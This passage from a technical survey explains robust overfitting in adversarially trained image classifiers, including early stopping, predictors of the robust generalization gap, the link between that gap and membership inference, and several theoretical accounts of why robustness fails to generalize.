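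Robust overfitting also occurs without an abrupt cut in the learning rate, although its timing on CIFAR-10 might suggest that the cut causes it. Rice and colleagues tried four alternative schedules, including a linear decline and a cosine curve. The smoother schedules produced smoother learning curves, but robust test error still rose eventually, and its lowest value was always higher than with the abrupt cut. On SVHN, where training began at a learning rate of 0.01, robust overfitting started before any cut. Under the Euclidean norm, it started after the ninth epoch.

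Network size did not explain this either. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training. Larger networks were more robust on test images, but the wider network's robust test error still rose by 7 percentage points late in training. At every width, the final network had a lower robust training error than the best checkpoint, so a comparison on training images alone would have favored the final network, which was less robust on test images.

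Robust overfitting differs from the failure in FGSM training where a network learns to withstand the single-step attack but not PGD. Running PGD on the training images reveals that failure but not robust overfitting, because the overfitted network does withstand PGD on those images. Robust overfitting can also occur in FGSM training: with a step size small enough to avoid the first failure, robust test error on CIFAR-10 still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

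### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest response is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images. The best checkpoints above were chosen on the test set, which makes their figures slightly optimistic. To measure this bias, Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint of an 18-layer network using a validation set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images held out from training. Its robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set, so the bias was negligible.

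Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, which penalizes changes in the network's predictions under attack, had a reported robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and many researchers regarded this as a substantial advance on PGD training. That result depended on using an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust test error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with the same architecture and early stopping reached 42.3% under the same 20-step attack. A difference in robust error between one method's best checkpoint and another's last one can therefore reflect the stopping rule more than the method.

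Rice and colleagues then tested standard remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network, each at its best setting. Two add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image, and mixup trains on weighted averages of pairs of images. The last adds images that an ordinary classifier has labelled.

| Remedy | Robust test error, best checkpoint (%) | Robust test error, end of training (%) |
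|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 (chosen checkpoint) |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Additional machine-labelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

An appendix to the paper lists 51.4% instead of 55.2% for the penalty on squared weights. No remedy did better at the end of training than early stopping alone. The best-checkpoint column shows what each remedy adds to early stopping, and only the additional images made a clear difference. With those images, robust test error in late training fluctuated over a range of almost 10 percentage points instead of rising steadily, even after the training error had settled, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

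Heavier penalties on the weights closed the gap between robust training and test error, but they also raised the robust test error, so both results were poor. Milder penalties did not stop the overfitting, and Rice and colleagues found no setting in between that removed it without harming robustness.

### The gap across 1,344 networks

Rice and colleagues trained about 75 networks. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 on CIFAR-10 and measured the robust accuracy of each on both training and test images, using 10-step PGD at 8/255. They varied eight settings:

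- the architecture (one 18-layer and two wide residual networks);
- the training method (ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES, or MART, a related method that gives more weight to misclassified examples);
- the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10);
- the optimizer (standard gradient descent, or a version that also perturbs the weights);
- the batch size (four values);
- random cropping and flipping of the images (with or without);
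- extra training data (with or without);
- early stopping (with or without).

The robust generalization gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every training image correctly under attack, but none of these exceeded 65% robust accuracy on test images, so their gaps were at least 35 points. A small gap was not necessarily a good result, because the sample includes ordinarily trained networks, which can have low robust accuracy on both training and test images. Training settings strongly influenced the gap, consistent with earlier findings on early stopping.

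Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, so a stronger one might produce a different gap between training and test robustness. Running AutoAttack on all the networks would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors, so Kim and colleagues instead compared the two attacks on 30 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The gaps under PGD and AutoAttack were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. PGD therefore seems adequate for ranking most models by their gap, though it can be inaccurate for individual ones.

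### Predicting the gap from training points

If some quantity measured on the training images predicted the gap between training and test robustness, a developer could estimate robustness on new images without holding any out. Researchers have pursued the same idea for ordinary accuracy. One approach uses margins, the distances from training examples to the decision boundary, measured in the input or in the network's output. Larger margins should go with better test accuracy.

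Measures of generalization have a mixed record even without attacks. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 of them on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and none was reliable in every setting, though some worked well in most. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile. A useful measure should stay nearly the same under modest changes to the optimizer, network size or stopping rule, because these changes barely affect how well a network generalizes.

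Kim and colleagues tested 17 measures against the robust generalization gap, calculating eight of them on both the original and the PGD-perturbed training images. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks. It is the share of pairs in which the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. The correlation is 1 for perfect agreement, −1 for perfect disagreement and 0 if the measure doesn't help predict which gap is larger.

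The average loss on perturbed training images had one of the strongest correlations with the gap, at −0.78, so in roughly 89% of pairs the network with the lower loss had the larger gap. The probability margin, a closely related measure, is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. Measured on the perturbed training images, it had a correlation of 0.79 with the gap, so larger margins went with worse generalization.

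The gap between robust training and test accuracy cannot exceed the training accuracy, so a network that fits the perturbed training images poorly cannot have a large gap. However, the networks with the highest robust test accuracy had an adversarial training loss between 0.5 and 1.0. Networks with a lower loss tended to do worse on test images, which agrees with what Rice and colleagues saw within single training runs.

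To control for how well networks fit the training set, Kim and colleagues grouped networks whose adversarial training losses were within 0.1 of each other. Most measures lost their predictive value within these groups. The best remaining predictor was the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, calculated on unperturbed training images. Its correlation with the gap was −0.35, so the network with longer gradients had the smaller gap in about two thirds of pairs. This casts some doubt on earlier proposals to make networks robust by keeping input gradients small.

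Several other popular measures did poorly:

- **Flatness.** Many researchers expect a network to generalize better if small changes to its parameters hardly affect its loss. Most measures of flatness had correlations with the gap near zero, or with the opposite sign.
- **Smoothness.** TRADES tries to keep predictions on perturbed images close to those on the originals. Networks with more similar predictions had larger gaps on average (a correlation of −0.45).
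- **Boundary thickness.** This measure of the region between two classes predicted the gap well among networks from PGD training, but not once Kim and colleagues included TRADES and MART.
- **Size of the weights.** One such measure had a correlation of 0.37 when the architecture was fixed and only 0.18 across architectures, because the architectures differ in the typical size of their weights.

Combining measures helped. For networks with an adversarial training loss of at most 1.5, Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

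gap ≈ 57.32 − 23.87 × (adversarial training loss) − 514.11 × (input gradient length),

with the gap in percentage points. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual gaps. According to this formula, reducing the adversarial training loss by 0.1 adds about 2.4 points to the gap if the gradient length stays the same.

The same two measures explained 91% of the variation in the gap but only 9% of the variation in robust test accuracy. The best combination of the training loss with one other measure explained 48% of the latter. This suggests that much of the success in predicting the gap comes from differences in robust training accuracy, which a developer can measure directly. A validation set is still the better way to estimate robustness on new images, since robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

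Some of the findings also held for more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including transformers and networks trained on generated images. Margins and input gradients still correlated with the gap, but the size of the weights did not correlate with it consistently. These are all correlations, and Kim and colleagues caution against calling one model superior to another because it scores better on some measure.

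### Membership inference and the total variation distance

Robust accuracy at a single budget captures only part of the difference between the training and test distributions. Membership inference attacks, which predict whether a given example was in a trained network's training set, are a way to probe the rest. Privacy researchers study these attacks because membership itself can be sensitive. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, point out that anyone in the training set of a hospital's model must have been a patient there.

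The best possible attack has a direct connection with distributional generalization. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and shows the attacker a random training example on heads or a fresh example on tails, together with the trained parameters. The pair (z, θ) then has distribution P₁ on heads and P₀ on tails, as in the definition of distributional generalization. Any fixed rule for guessing corresponds to an event K, the set of pairs for which the attacker answers "member". The attacker is right about a member with probability P₁(K) and wrong about a non-member with probability P₀(K). The membership advantage is the difference:

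advantage = P₁(K) − P₀(K).

The largest value of this difference over all events is the total variation distance between P₁ and P₀, so the best advantage equals that distance. An attacker achieves this advantage by answering "member" exactly when a pair is more likely under P₁ than under P₀, and randomizing the answer cannot improve on it.

Kulynych and colleagues, in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, use distributional generalization to state necessary and sufficient conditions for preventing these attacks. If a training procedure satisfies distributional generalization at level τ, no attacker who sees only the example z and the parameters θ has an advantage above τ. Conversely, if no such attacker can beat chance, every property of the network, including its loss after PGD, has the same distribution on training and unseen examples.

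Advantage translates directly into accuracy. When half of the examples are members, the attacker guesses correctly with probability

½ P₁(K) + ½ (1 − P₀(K)) = ½ + ½ × advantage.

Suppose a network has robust accuracy of 90% on training examples and 50% on unseen ones. An attacker runs PGD on each example and guesses "member" if the network withstands the attack. Given 100 members and 100 non-members, the attacker correctly identifies the 90 members on which the network withstands PGD and the 50 non-members on which it fails. That makes 140 correct guesses out of 200, or 70%, which agrees with the formula for an advantage of 0.4. The 50-point gap that Schmidt and colleagues reported would give 75%.

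The total variation distance between training and held-out points, measured on the 0/1 error after the projected gradient descent attack, is 0.4, so no rule that uses only this error can tell them apart with more than 70% accuracy. An attacker who also uses the loss, or several perturbation budgets, might do better.

An accuracy of 70% can still leave the attacker very unsure about a particular person if members are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. The same rule flags 90 of them along with 4,950 of the 9,900 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are members. A modest average accuracy can also hide a few examples that are easy to identify, so Song and Mittal (2020) propose a risk score for each example in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*.

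The risk can also vary between groups. Kulynych and colleagues proved that, for every group, it is at most the amount by which one training example can change the distribution of trained models, measured in total variation distance. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) summarizes this result.

An attack gives only a lower bound on the true distance, and a poor attack's bound can be far too low. Song and Mittal argue that earlier work may have severely underestimated the leakage because it relied on neural network attacks. They got stronger results by improving simpler attacks that did not use neural networks. More recently, *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) showed that different attacks identify different training examples. It also notes that the loss, a single number, may omit useful detail in the network's full list of confidence scores.

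### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Song and colleagues found that, as expected, a larger robust generalization gap makes training examples easier to recognize. They tested membership inference on networks trained with six defences. Three of these, including PGD training, estimate the worst perturbation with an attack, and the other three calculate a proven upper bound on the loss. Membership inference was more successful against all six than against ordinarily trained networks. Its advantage was up to 4.5 times as large on Yale Face (portraits), 2 times on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

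These ratios partly reflect low starting points. An advantage cannot exceed 1, so one that increased 4.5-fold must have been at most 0.22 against the undefended network, which corresponds to a guessing accuracy of at most 61%.

Song and colleagues illustrate the effect with two CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry and colleagues. The ordinary network correctly classified 100% of unperturbed training images and 95% of unperturbed test images. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 99% and 87%. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the network classifies an image correctly would have an advantage of 0.05 against the first network and 0.12 against the second. The training and test loss distributions were also visibly further apart for the adversarially trained network.

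The gap between training and test accuracy is much larger under a PGD attack. The adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues' wide network implies robust accuracy of roughly 97% or more on the training images, while its robust accuracy on test images was 50.0% under the seven-step attack. Guessing that an image was in the training set whenever the network still classifies it correctly under attack would give an advantage of about 0.47, or a guessing accuracy of about 73%. Both of these figures are estimates, because the training accuracy is inferred from an average loss.

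Song and colleagues designed two new membership attacks for robust networks, one using predictions on adversarially perturbed inputs and the other using proven worst-case predictions. Both identified training points more accurately than the usual attack, which uses the network's confidence on the unperturbed input. They also found that leakage depends on how well robustness generalizes, the perturbation budget in training and the network's capacity.

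Distance to the decision boundary can also indicate whether a point was in the training set. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can search for the smallest perturbation that changes it, and answer "member" if this perturbation is large. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) and *Evaluating Membership Inference Through Adversarial Robustness* (2022) take this approach.

Suppose that in this kind of attack, the attacker knows the correct label, counts the distance as zero for a misclassified example, and answers "member" when the distance exceeds γ. The advantage then equals the robust generalization gap at budget γ, provided that the same search defines both. By trying different thresholds, the attacker can find the budget at which the gap is largest. For the Mądry network, a threshold of zero gives an advantage of 0.12, and a threshold of 8/255 gives about 0.47.

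This rule should work less well on recent networks. The best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have about 75% robust test accuracy at 8/255. Even if such a model withstood the attack on every training image, the rule's advantage at that budget would be about 0.25, which corresponds to a guessing accuracy of 62.5%. Other thresholds, or attacks that use the loss and the confidence scores, could still reveal more.

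## Why robustness fits the training points and fails on others

Researchers have proposed four main causes for the robust generalization gap and for the decline in robust test accuracy late in training: too few training examples, memorization of difficult examples, perturbed images that become harder to learn from as training proceeds, and an attack whose perturbations change sharply with tiny changes in the network. Some could explain the whole gap, while others could mainly explain the late decline.

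### Too few examples

Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples any training method would need to produce a robust classifier. Their main result concerns an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1, and inputs with d coordinates. Class +1 is centred at μ and class −1 at −μ, and each input is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The length of μ is √d, so a typical coordinate of μ has magnitude about 1. In high dimensions σ is much larger than this, because it is a small constant times d^(1/4), so any single coordinate of an input gives little information about its class.

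A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of the inner product of w and x. One training example is enough for this learner to classify unperturbed inputs well. The d weak clues add up to a score of about d for the correct class, while the noise terms largely cancel and contribute only about σ²√d, a small fraction of d.

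Under attack, the noise in w no longer cancels, because a maximum-norm attacker can lower the score by γ times the sum of the absolute weights. After one example, most of each weight is noise of size σ, so the attacker can lower the score by about γσd, which exceeds the score itself once γ is larger than roughly 1/σ. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the learner needs at least about γ²σ² examples, or a constant times γ²√d.

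For example, let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and γ = 0.25, and let every coordinate of μ be 1 or −1.

| Training examples | Average score | Spread of scores | Score removed by attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 10,200 | about half |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 5,400 | under 0.1% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 700 | 2,900 | practically zero |

With one training example, the error on unperturbed inputs is already far below 1%, yet the attack succeeds about half the time. Four examples are enough to fix this here, but for a fixed perturbation budget the number needed grows as √d, so a hundredfold increase in dimension requires about ten times as many.

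Other learning algorithms could not do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if μ is itself random and n is below a constant times γ²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is close to the error of always predicting the same class. Given the n training examples, new inputs of class +1 follow a Gaussian distribution with some centre z, and those of class −1 follow the same distribution centred at −z. When n is small, every coordinate of z is smaller than γ, so the attacker can subtract z from each input of class +1 and add z to each input of class −1, without knowing which classifier the learner chose. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

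The result depends strongly on the data. In a second artificial problem, every coordinate is 1 or −1, and each example is its class's pattern with some coordinates flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 removes every perturbation smaller than 1, and then needs only one example. This probably explains why networks reach high robust test accuracy on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits with 60,000 images or fewer.

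Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and tested them with 20-step PGD. For each subset size and test perturbation limit, they kept the best result over all training perturbation limits and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took far more training images under attack than without one. SVHN's more than 600,000 training images were enough for accuracy to level off, and this took far fewer images for accuracy on unperturbed images than for robust accuracy. A fixed thresholding layer sharply reduced the training images needed on MNIST but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts for images that are not black and white.

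This is good evidence that robustness needs more data, and it suggests that CIFAR-10 may be too small for the networks of the time. It does not explain why robust test accuracy rises and then falls late in a run, since the training set stays the same size throughout. The theorem also concerns only the best any learner can do on new inputs, so it does not explain how a network comes to withstand attacks on nearly all of its training images.

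### Memorizing difficult examples

Large networks can withstand attacks on training images without learning anything that applies to new ones. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, so a network could fit them only by memorizing individual images. A wide residual network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on these labels at a budget of 8/255.

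Standard PGD training failed to fit the random labels, although TRADES fitted them with a network of the same capacity. Dong and colleagues trace this failure to unstable gradients. A small change in the parameters can move the worst-case perturbation, and with it the direction of the next training step. TRADES includes a separate loss on unperturbed images, which the network fits first. PGD training also fitted the random labels when it started on unperturbed images and gradually shifted the weight to perturbed ones.

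They then proposed that robust overfitting comes from memorizing labels that are too certain. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 for every perturbed image, but some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and their worst-case perturbations may deserve much less confidence. For these images, the usual label acts like a wrong label, and the network can fit it only by memorizing it.

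Two observations support this idea. Robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets, where the labels remain appropriate. The same images also tend to be difficult for networks trained from different random starts. The rank correlation between these networks' adversarial losses on the training images was 0.85, so the difficulty comes mostly from the data, not from a particular run.

Dong and colleagues also tested a remedy that penalized the network for departing from a running average of its past predictions on each training image. This discourages sudden confidence in difficult images. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy under 10-step PGD fell only from 55.8% at the best checkpoint to 54.8% at the end of training. Without the penalty, it fell from 52.6% to 44.9%. Results under AutoAttack were similar. The penalty removed most of the late decline, but robust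 accuracy was still below 56%, so memorizing overconfident labels cannot be the main reason for the shortfall on new images.

*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by average loss under attack over a training run, then adversarially trained 18-layer networks on the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 random images. Robust test accuracy declined for the network trained on random images but not for the one trained on easy images. The network trained on hard images did little better than guessing on the test set under attack, even with longer training or a different optimizer. Ordinary training on the hard images still produced a useful classifier.

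The order of learning fits this account. When Liu and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images, the loss on easy images dropped first. Late in training, the loss on hard images fell fastest while the robust test error rose. With early stopping, however, networks continued to benefit from adding harder images to the training set, so simply discarding the hard images is not the best response. Some of the hardest images are ambiguous or mislabelled, but others evidently contain useful information.

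Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why hard examples do damage. To fit them under attack, a network's output has to change steeply between nearby inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output per unit change in input, and they prove a lower bound on it that increases with the difficulty of the examples and with the attack budget. For networks trained at 8/255, they estimated the constant at about 145,000 after training on easy images, 936,000 on random images and 5.7 million on hard images. These estimates are upper bounds, because calculating the true constants would take too much computation. A steep slope somewhere in the input space also doesn't prove that the function is steep near test images, so the argument is only suggestive.

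Memorization must also leave accuracy on unperturbed test images intact, since this stays above 80% on CIFAR-10. Li and Li (2023), in *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show how both can happen in one classifier. Take an ordinary, non-robust classifier f and change its output only near the training examples:

- if x is within γ of a training example xᵢ, predict that example's label yᵢ;
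- otherwise, predict f(x).

If different classes are more than 2γ apart, as they appear to be in standard image datasets, these neighbourhoods never conflict, so the new classifier withstands every allowed perturbation of every training example. New images almost never fall within the neighbourhoods, so the new classifier is as accurate as f on those images and as easy to attack.

Li and Li prove that a network can approximate this patchwork using the parameters for f plus a number roughly proportional to the number of training examples times the input dimension. In the worst case, a classifier that is robust on new inputs needs a number of parameters exponential in the dimension. Training might therefore arrive at the patchwork because it is the simpler solution. Real networks cannot be pure patchworks, however, because adversarial training makes them far more robust on test images than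 ordinary training does.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments with networks of different widths show both effects. The figures are percentages for 34-layer wide residual networks after PGD training at 8/255.

| Width factor | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Accuracy on unperturbed test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 82.6 |
| 2 | 79.8 | 43.7 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 97.4 | 46.3 | 85.8 |
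| 10 | 99.6 | 50.1 | 86.1 |

Most of the added capacity went into fitting the training images. Robust accuracy rose by 35 points on the training set and 7 points on the test set.

Li and Li also analysed how training could lead to this outcome. In their artificial images, one patch contains a signal that indicates the class, and the other patches contain random noise. The attacker may alter only the signal patch, but the budget is large enough to remove almost all of the signal. A small convolutional network first learns part of the signal. The perturbed images then contain too little signal for it to learn more, so it reduces the loss by memorizing the noise in each training image. This lets the network classify perturbed training images correctly, but it doesn't help with new images because their noise is different.

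In a simulation with 20 training images, robust accuracy was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on the test set, with 98.5% accuracy on unperturbed test images. The attack budget equalled the full strength of the signal, so an attacker could make images of the two classes identical, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust test accuracy. This limit partly explains the low test result. The simulation is more informative about how a network can fit the training set when the signal is unavailable.

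### Perturbed images that become harder to learn

PGD perturbs the images again as the network changes, so during adversarial training the network learns from a sequence of distributions of perturbed images. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, investigated whether the later distributions are harder to learn from, independently of the network that produced them.

They saved checkpoints during adversarial training and repeated the following steps for each one:

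1. Run PGD against the checkpoint on every training image and every test image.
2. Train a new network from a random start on the perturbed training images, using ordinary training.
3. Measure its error on the perturbed test images.

The new network shares no parameters with the checkpoint and is not attacked itself, so a large rise in its test error means that the perturbed images have become harder to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the error rose from 3.6% to 23.9% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, just as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose earlier, from 21.7% at checkpoint 20 to 38.5% at checkpoint 60, and robust overfitting also began earlier. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error remained low. Stronger penalties on large weights during adversarial training reduced both the robust generalization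 gap and the new networks' error.

These results show that part of the difficulty comes from the perturbed data. To explain it, Tian and Mao measured how consistent the perturbations are. They started PGD from pairs of random points near the same image and computed the average squared distance between the two perturbed images, which they call local dispersion. It grew during training, even though the perturbed images on average moved closer to the originals. Perturbations of the same image increasingly pointed in different directions, so a perturbed training image became less useful for predicting how a similar test image would look after an attack.

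They also prove an upper bound on the generalization gap for data perturbed in this way, and it increases with local dispersion. The bound can explain the direction of the change but hardly its size. Both PGD results must lie in the same box around the image, which limits how far apart they can be, so the part of the bound that depends on the perturbations can vary by a factor of at most three if the smoothness of the new network stays the same. On CIFAR-10 the measured error rose more than sixfold.

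The experiments do not establish which is cause and which is effect. Tian and Mao suspect that dispersion increases because memorizing perturbed training images makes the network's decision boundary more complex. If so, the harder data are a consequence of memorization, although they may in turn make further training worse.

### An attack that reacts sharply to small changes

The same researchers later studied one component of PGD that could make the perturbations erratic. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, ask how far a perturbed input moves when the network's parameters change slightly. If J(z; θ) is the perturbed input that an attack produces from example z and parameters θ, the expansiveness of the attack is

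q = max of ‖J(z; θ) − J(z; θ′)‖ / ‖θ − θ′‖,

taken over all examples z and all pairs of parameters more than a small distance c apart. (Strictly, it is a supremum, which the ratio may only approach.) A small q means that similar networks lead to similar perturbations.

PGD under the maximum norm uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which makes q large. For example, suppose a linear classifier has score s = wx₁ + x₂ and the input (0.50, 0.40) has class +1. Changing w slightly, from 0.001 to −0.001, changes the first gradient coordinate of the loss from about −0.0004 to about 0.0004. The table shows how far x₁ moves for each weight in one step of size 0.20 when the attack uses the sign, the raw gradient g, or the smooth function tanh(10g).

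| Step uses | Move for w = 0.001 | Move for w = −0.001 | Distance between moves | Distance divided by change in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of gradient | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 200 |
| tanh(10g) | −0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.8 |
| Raw gradient | −0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.00016 | 0.08 |

If the two weights were a thousand times closer together, the ratio for the sign would be a thousand times larger, while the other two ratios would barely change. The ratio for the sign therefore has no upper limit unless the definition excludes parameter changes smaller than c. In an image with thousands of coordinates, many gradient signs can flip at once.

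Expansiveness matters for generalization because of a chain of effects. Replacing one training example changes the final parameters, the changed parameters alter the perturbation of a given input, and the altered perturbation changes the loss. If the total effect is small for every example, the average loss on the training set must be close to the average on new data. Tian and Mao express this as

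gap ≤ (a + b·q₁)·Δ + 2γ√d·b·P.

Here q₁ is the expansiveness of the attack used for evaluation, and a and b are the largest rates at which the loss can change with the parameters and with the input. Δ is the worst-case average distance between the parameters that result from two training sets differing in one example. P is the probability that these two parameter vectors are within c of each other. The definition of q does not apply at that range, so the perturbed inputs could lie in opposite corners of the box, 2γ√d apart.

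A second inequality limits Δ after T training steps on n examples:

Δ ≤ (C/n) · [1 + r + r² + … + r^T], with r = 2 + M·q₂.

The constants C and M depend on the smoothness of the loss, and q₂ is the expansiveness of the attack used in training. The bound on the gap shrinks with more examples and grows with more training steps or a more expansive attack in either training or evaluation.

For smooth attacks and a fixed number of steps, the bound goes to zero as n increases. For PGD with the sign function, it levels off at a constant above zero. More data bring the two parameter vectors closer together, so c must shrink to keep P small, but a smaller c allows a larger q₁. This argument therefore can't establish whether the gap persists with unlimited data.

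The bound is also far too loose to predict the gap of a real network. Since r is at least 2, the sum in brackets is larger than 2^T, which exceeds the number of training images in CIFAR-10 (50,000) after 16 steps, and a normal training run has tens of thousands of steps. The paper cautions that an upper bound may not explain poor generalization, and relies on experiments for support.

Tian and Mao replaced the sign of the gradient g in PGD training with tanh(kg), which approaches the sign function as k grows. Smaller values of k gave smaller generalization gaps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, test error under the training attack rose late in training for k = 100,000, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but not for k = 10. However, networks trained with a small k were vulnerable to standard PGD even on their training images, so the gap was smaller partly because robustness was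 poor on both training and held-out images.

It is also unclear whether lower expansiveness was responsible. A small k makes the perturbations less erratic but also smaller, as the example above illustrates, and Dong and colleagues found that small perturbations don't cause robust overfitting. A fairer comparison would use attacks of equal strength. Tian and Mao came closer to this with a family of step rules that ranges from changing a single coordinate to applying the sign function to all of them. They adjusted the step sizes to keep the search regions equal in volume. Nearly all of these attacks led to gaps above 30 percentage points, and the gap tended to grow as the rule approached the sign function. But standard PGD was again the strongest attack, so strength and expansiveness still increased together.

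### Two theoretical results from 2026

The law of robustness is a theorem about fitting noisy labels. In its original form, it shows that a model needs far more parameters to fit them with a smooth function than to fit them at all. Whether this affects robustness on new data was an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a short argument about the squared error of a function f.

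Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, and let e be its average squared error on the unperturbed training data. A perturbation of size γ changes the output by at most Lγ, so the average error on the training set under attack is at most (√e + Lγ)². On new data, the error cannot be lower than the variance v of the label noise, which no function can predict. The robust generalization gap, measured here as test error minus training error, is therefore at least

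v − (√e + Lγ)².

With v = 0.25, e = 0.01 and Lγ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. A function that fits noise and is smooth around the training points must have a robust generalization gap. This agrees with the memorization account, which attributes the gap to fitting unsuitable labels.

The result does little to explain why attacks make generalization so much worse. The lower bound is largest at γ = 0, where it describes the ordinary overfitting of noise, and it falls as the budget increases. More and colleagues also derive how steep a function must be to fit n noisy examples robustly. In their general analysis, the steepness L must grow at least like n^(1/d), the same rate as without an attack. For 50,000 images with 3,072 coordinates, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this growth is negligible for image data. When they consider only functions with a small loss, the required steepness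 does depend on the budget.

Overfitting under attack can be harmless. In benign overfitting, a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still performs well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can occur for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. Their artificial images resemble those of Li and Li, with one signal patch and several noise patches, but here the attacker may perturb every patch.

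The outcome depends on the budget γ per patch compared with the length A of the signal. If γ is below roughly A divided by a logarithmic factor, the transformer learns to attend to the signal much as it would without an attack. At larger budgets, up to a constant fraction of A, the perturbations prevent it from learning where to look. It then weights all patches almost equally and behaves like a linear model, which needs a stronger signal or more training examples to succeed. In both cases, the adversarial training loss becomes as small as desired, and the robust test error is at most

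exp( −K · (A/σ)² · (1 − γ/A)² ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and K is a constant. At γ = 0 this is the bound on the error for unperturbed images. A budget of half the signal length divides the exponent by four, so a bound of one in 100 million becomes one in 100. As γ approaches A, the bound loses all force, and Zhang and colleagues find that large perturbations do cause harmful overfitting.

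This helps reconcile the theorem with the opposite result of Li and Li, whose attacker can remove almost the entire signal. A network that fits its training images under attack can generalize well if enough signal survives; otherwise it must rely on memorized noise. Neither theorem establishes which case applies to photographs. The transformer result requires, among other conditions, that the number of coordinates per patch exceed the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, each patch would need more than 2.5 billion coordinates, but an entire image has only 3,072. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet agree with their theory, but the robust overfitting ordinarily seen on CIFAR-10 shows that benign overfitting is not the usual outcome there.

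### Which explanations are compatible

A shortage of data and memorization are compatible explanations. A large network with too few examples to learn a robust rule can still lower its training loss by memorizing the difficult images that remain once it has learned the rest. Early stopping partly separates the two effects. It prevents most of the late decline in robust test accuracy, which memorization explains best, but leaves that accuracy at around 50 to 57% on CIFAR-10 in the experiments described here. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues more plausibly explains the remaining shortfall, although nobody has shown how many photographs robustness requires.

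Harder perturbed data and erratic attacks are best seen as descriptions of how memorization unfolds during training. A complex decision boundary makes the gradient change direction between nearby points, and the sign function magnifies these changes. The late drop in loss on hard images, the growing dispersion and the fall in robust test accuracy all occur in the same phase, which fits this view. Comparing dispersion between networks trained on easy images and networks trained on hard ones would show whether memorization drives it.

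Tian and Mao cite an account that attributes robust overfitting to training images with a low adversarial loss, whereas Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues attribute it to those with a high one. The experiments on easy and hard subsets support the second view, at least for training sets of 10,000 images. In the Gaussian problem, no change to the training attack, including making it smoother, can replace missing data, because the lower bound on the number of examples holds for every learning algorithm.

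Expansiveness matters to the stability argument only because the argument measures distances between parameter vectors, and an attack can magnify those distances. If replacing one training example barely changes the probability of any set of trained parameters, the attack has nothing to magnify, whether or not it uses the sign function.

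## Differential privacy as a guarantee of matching

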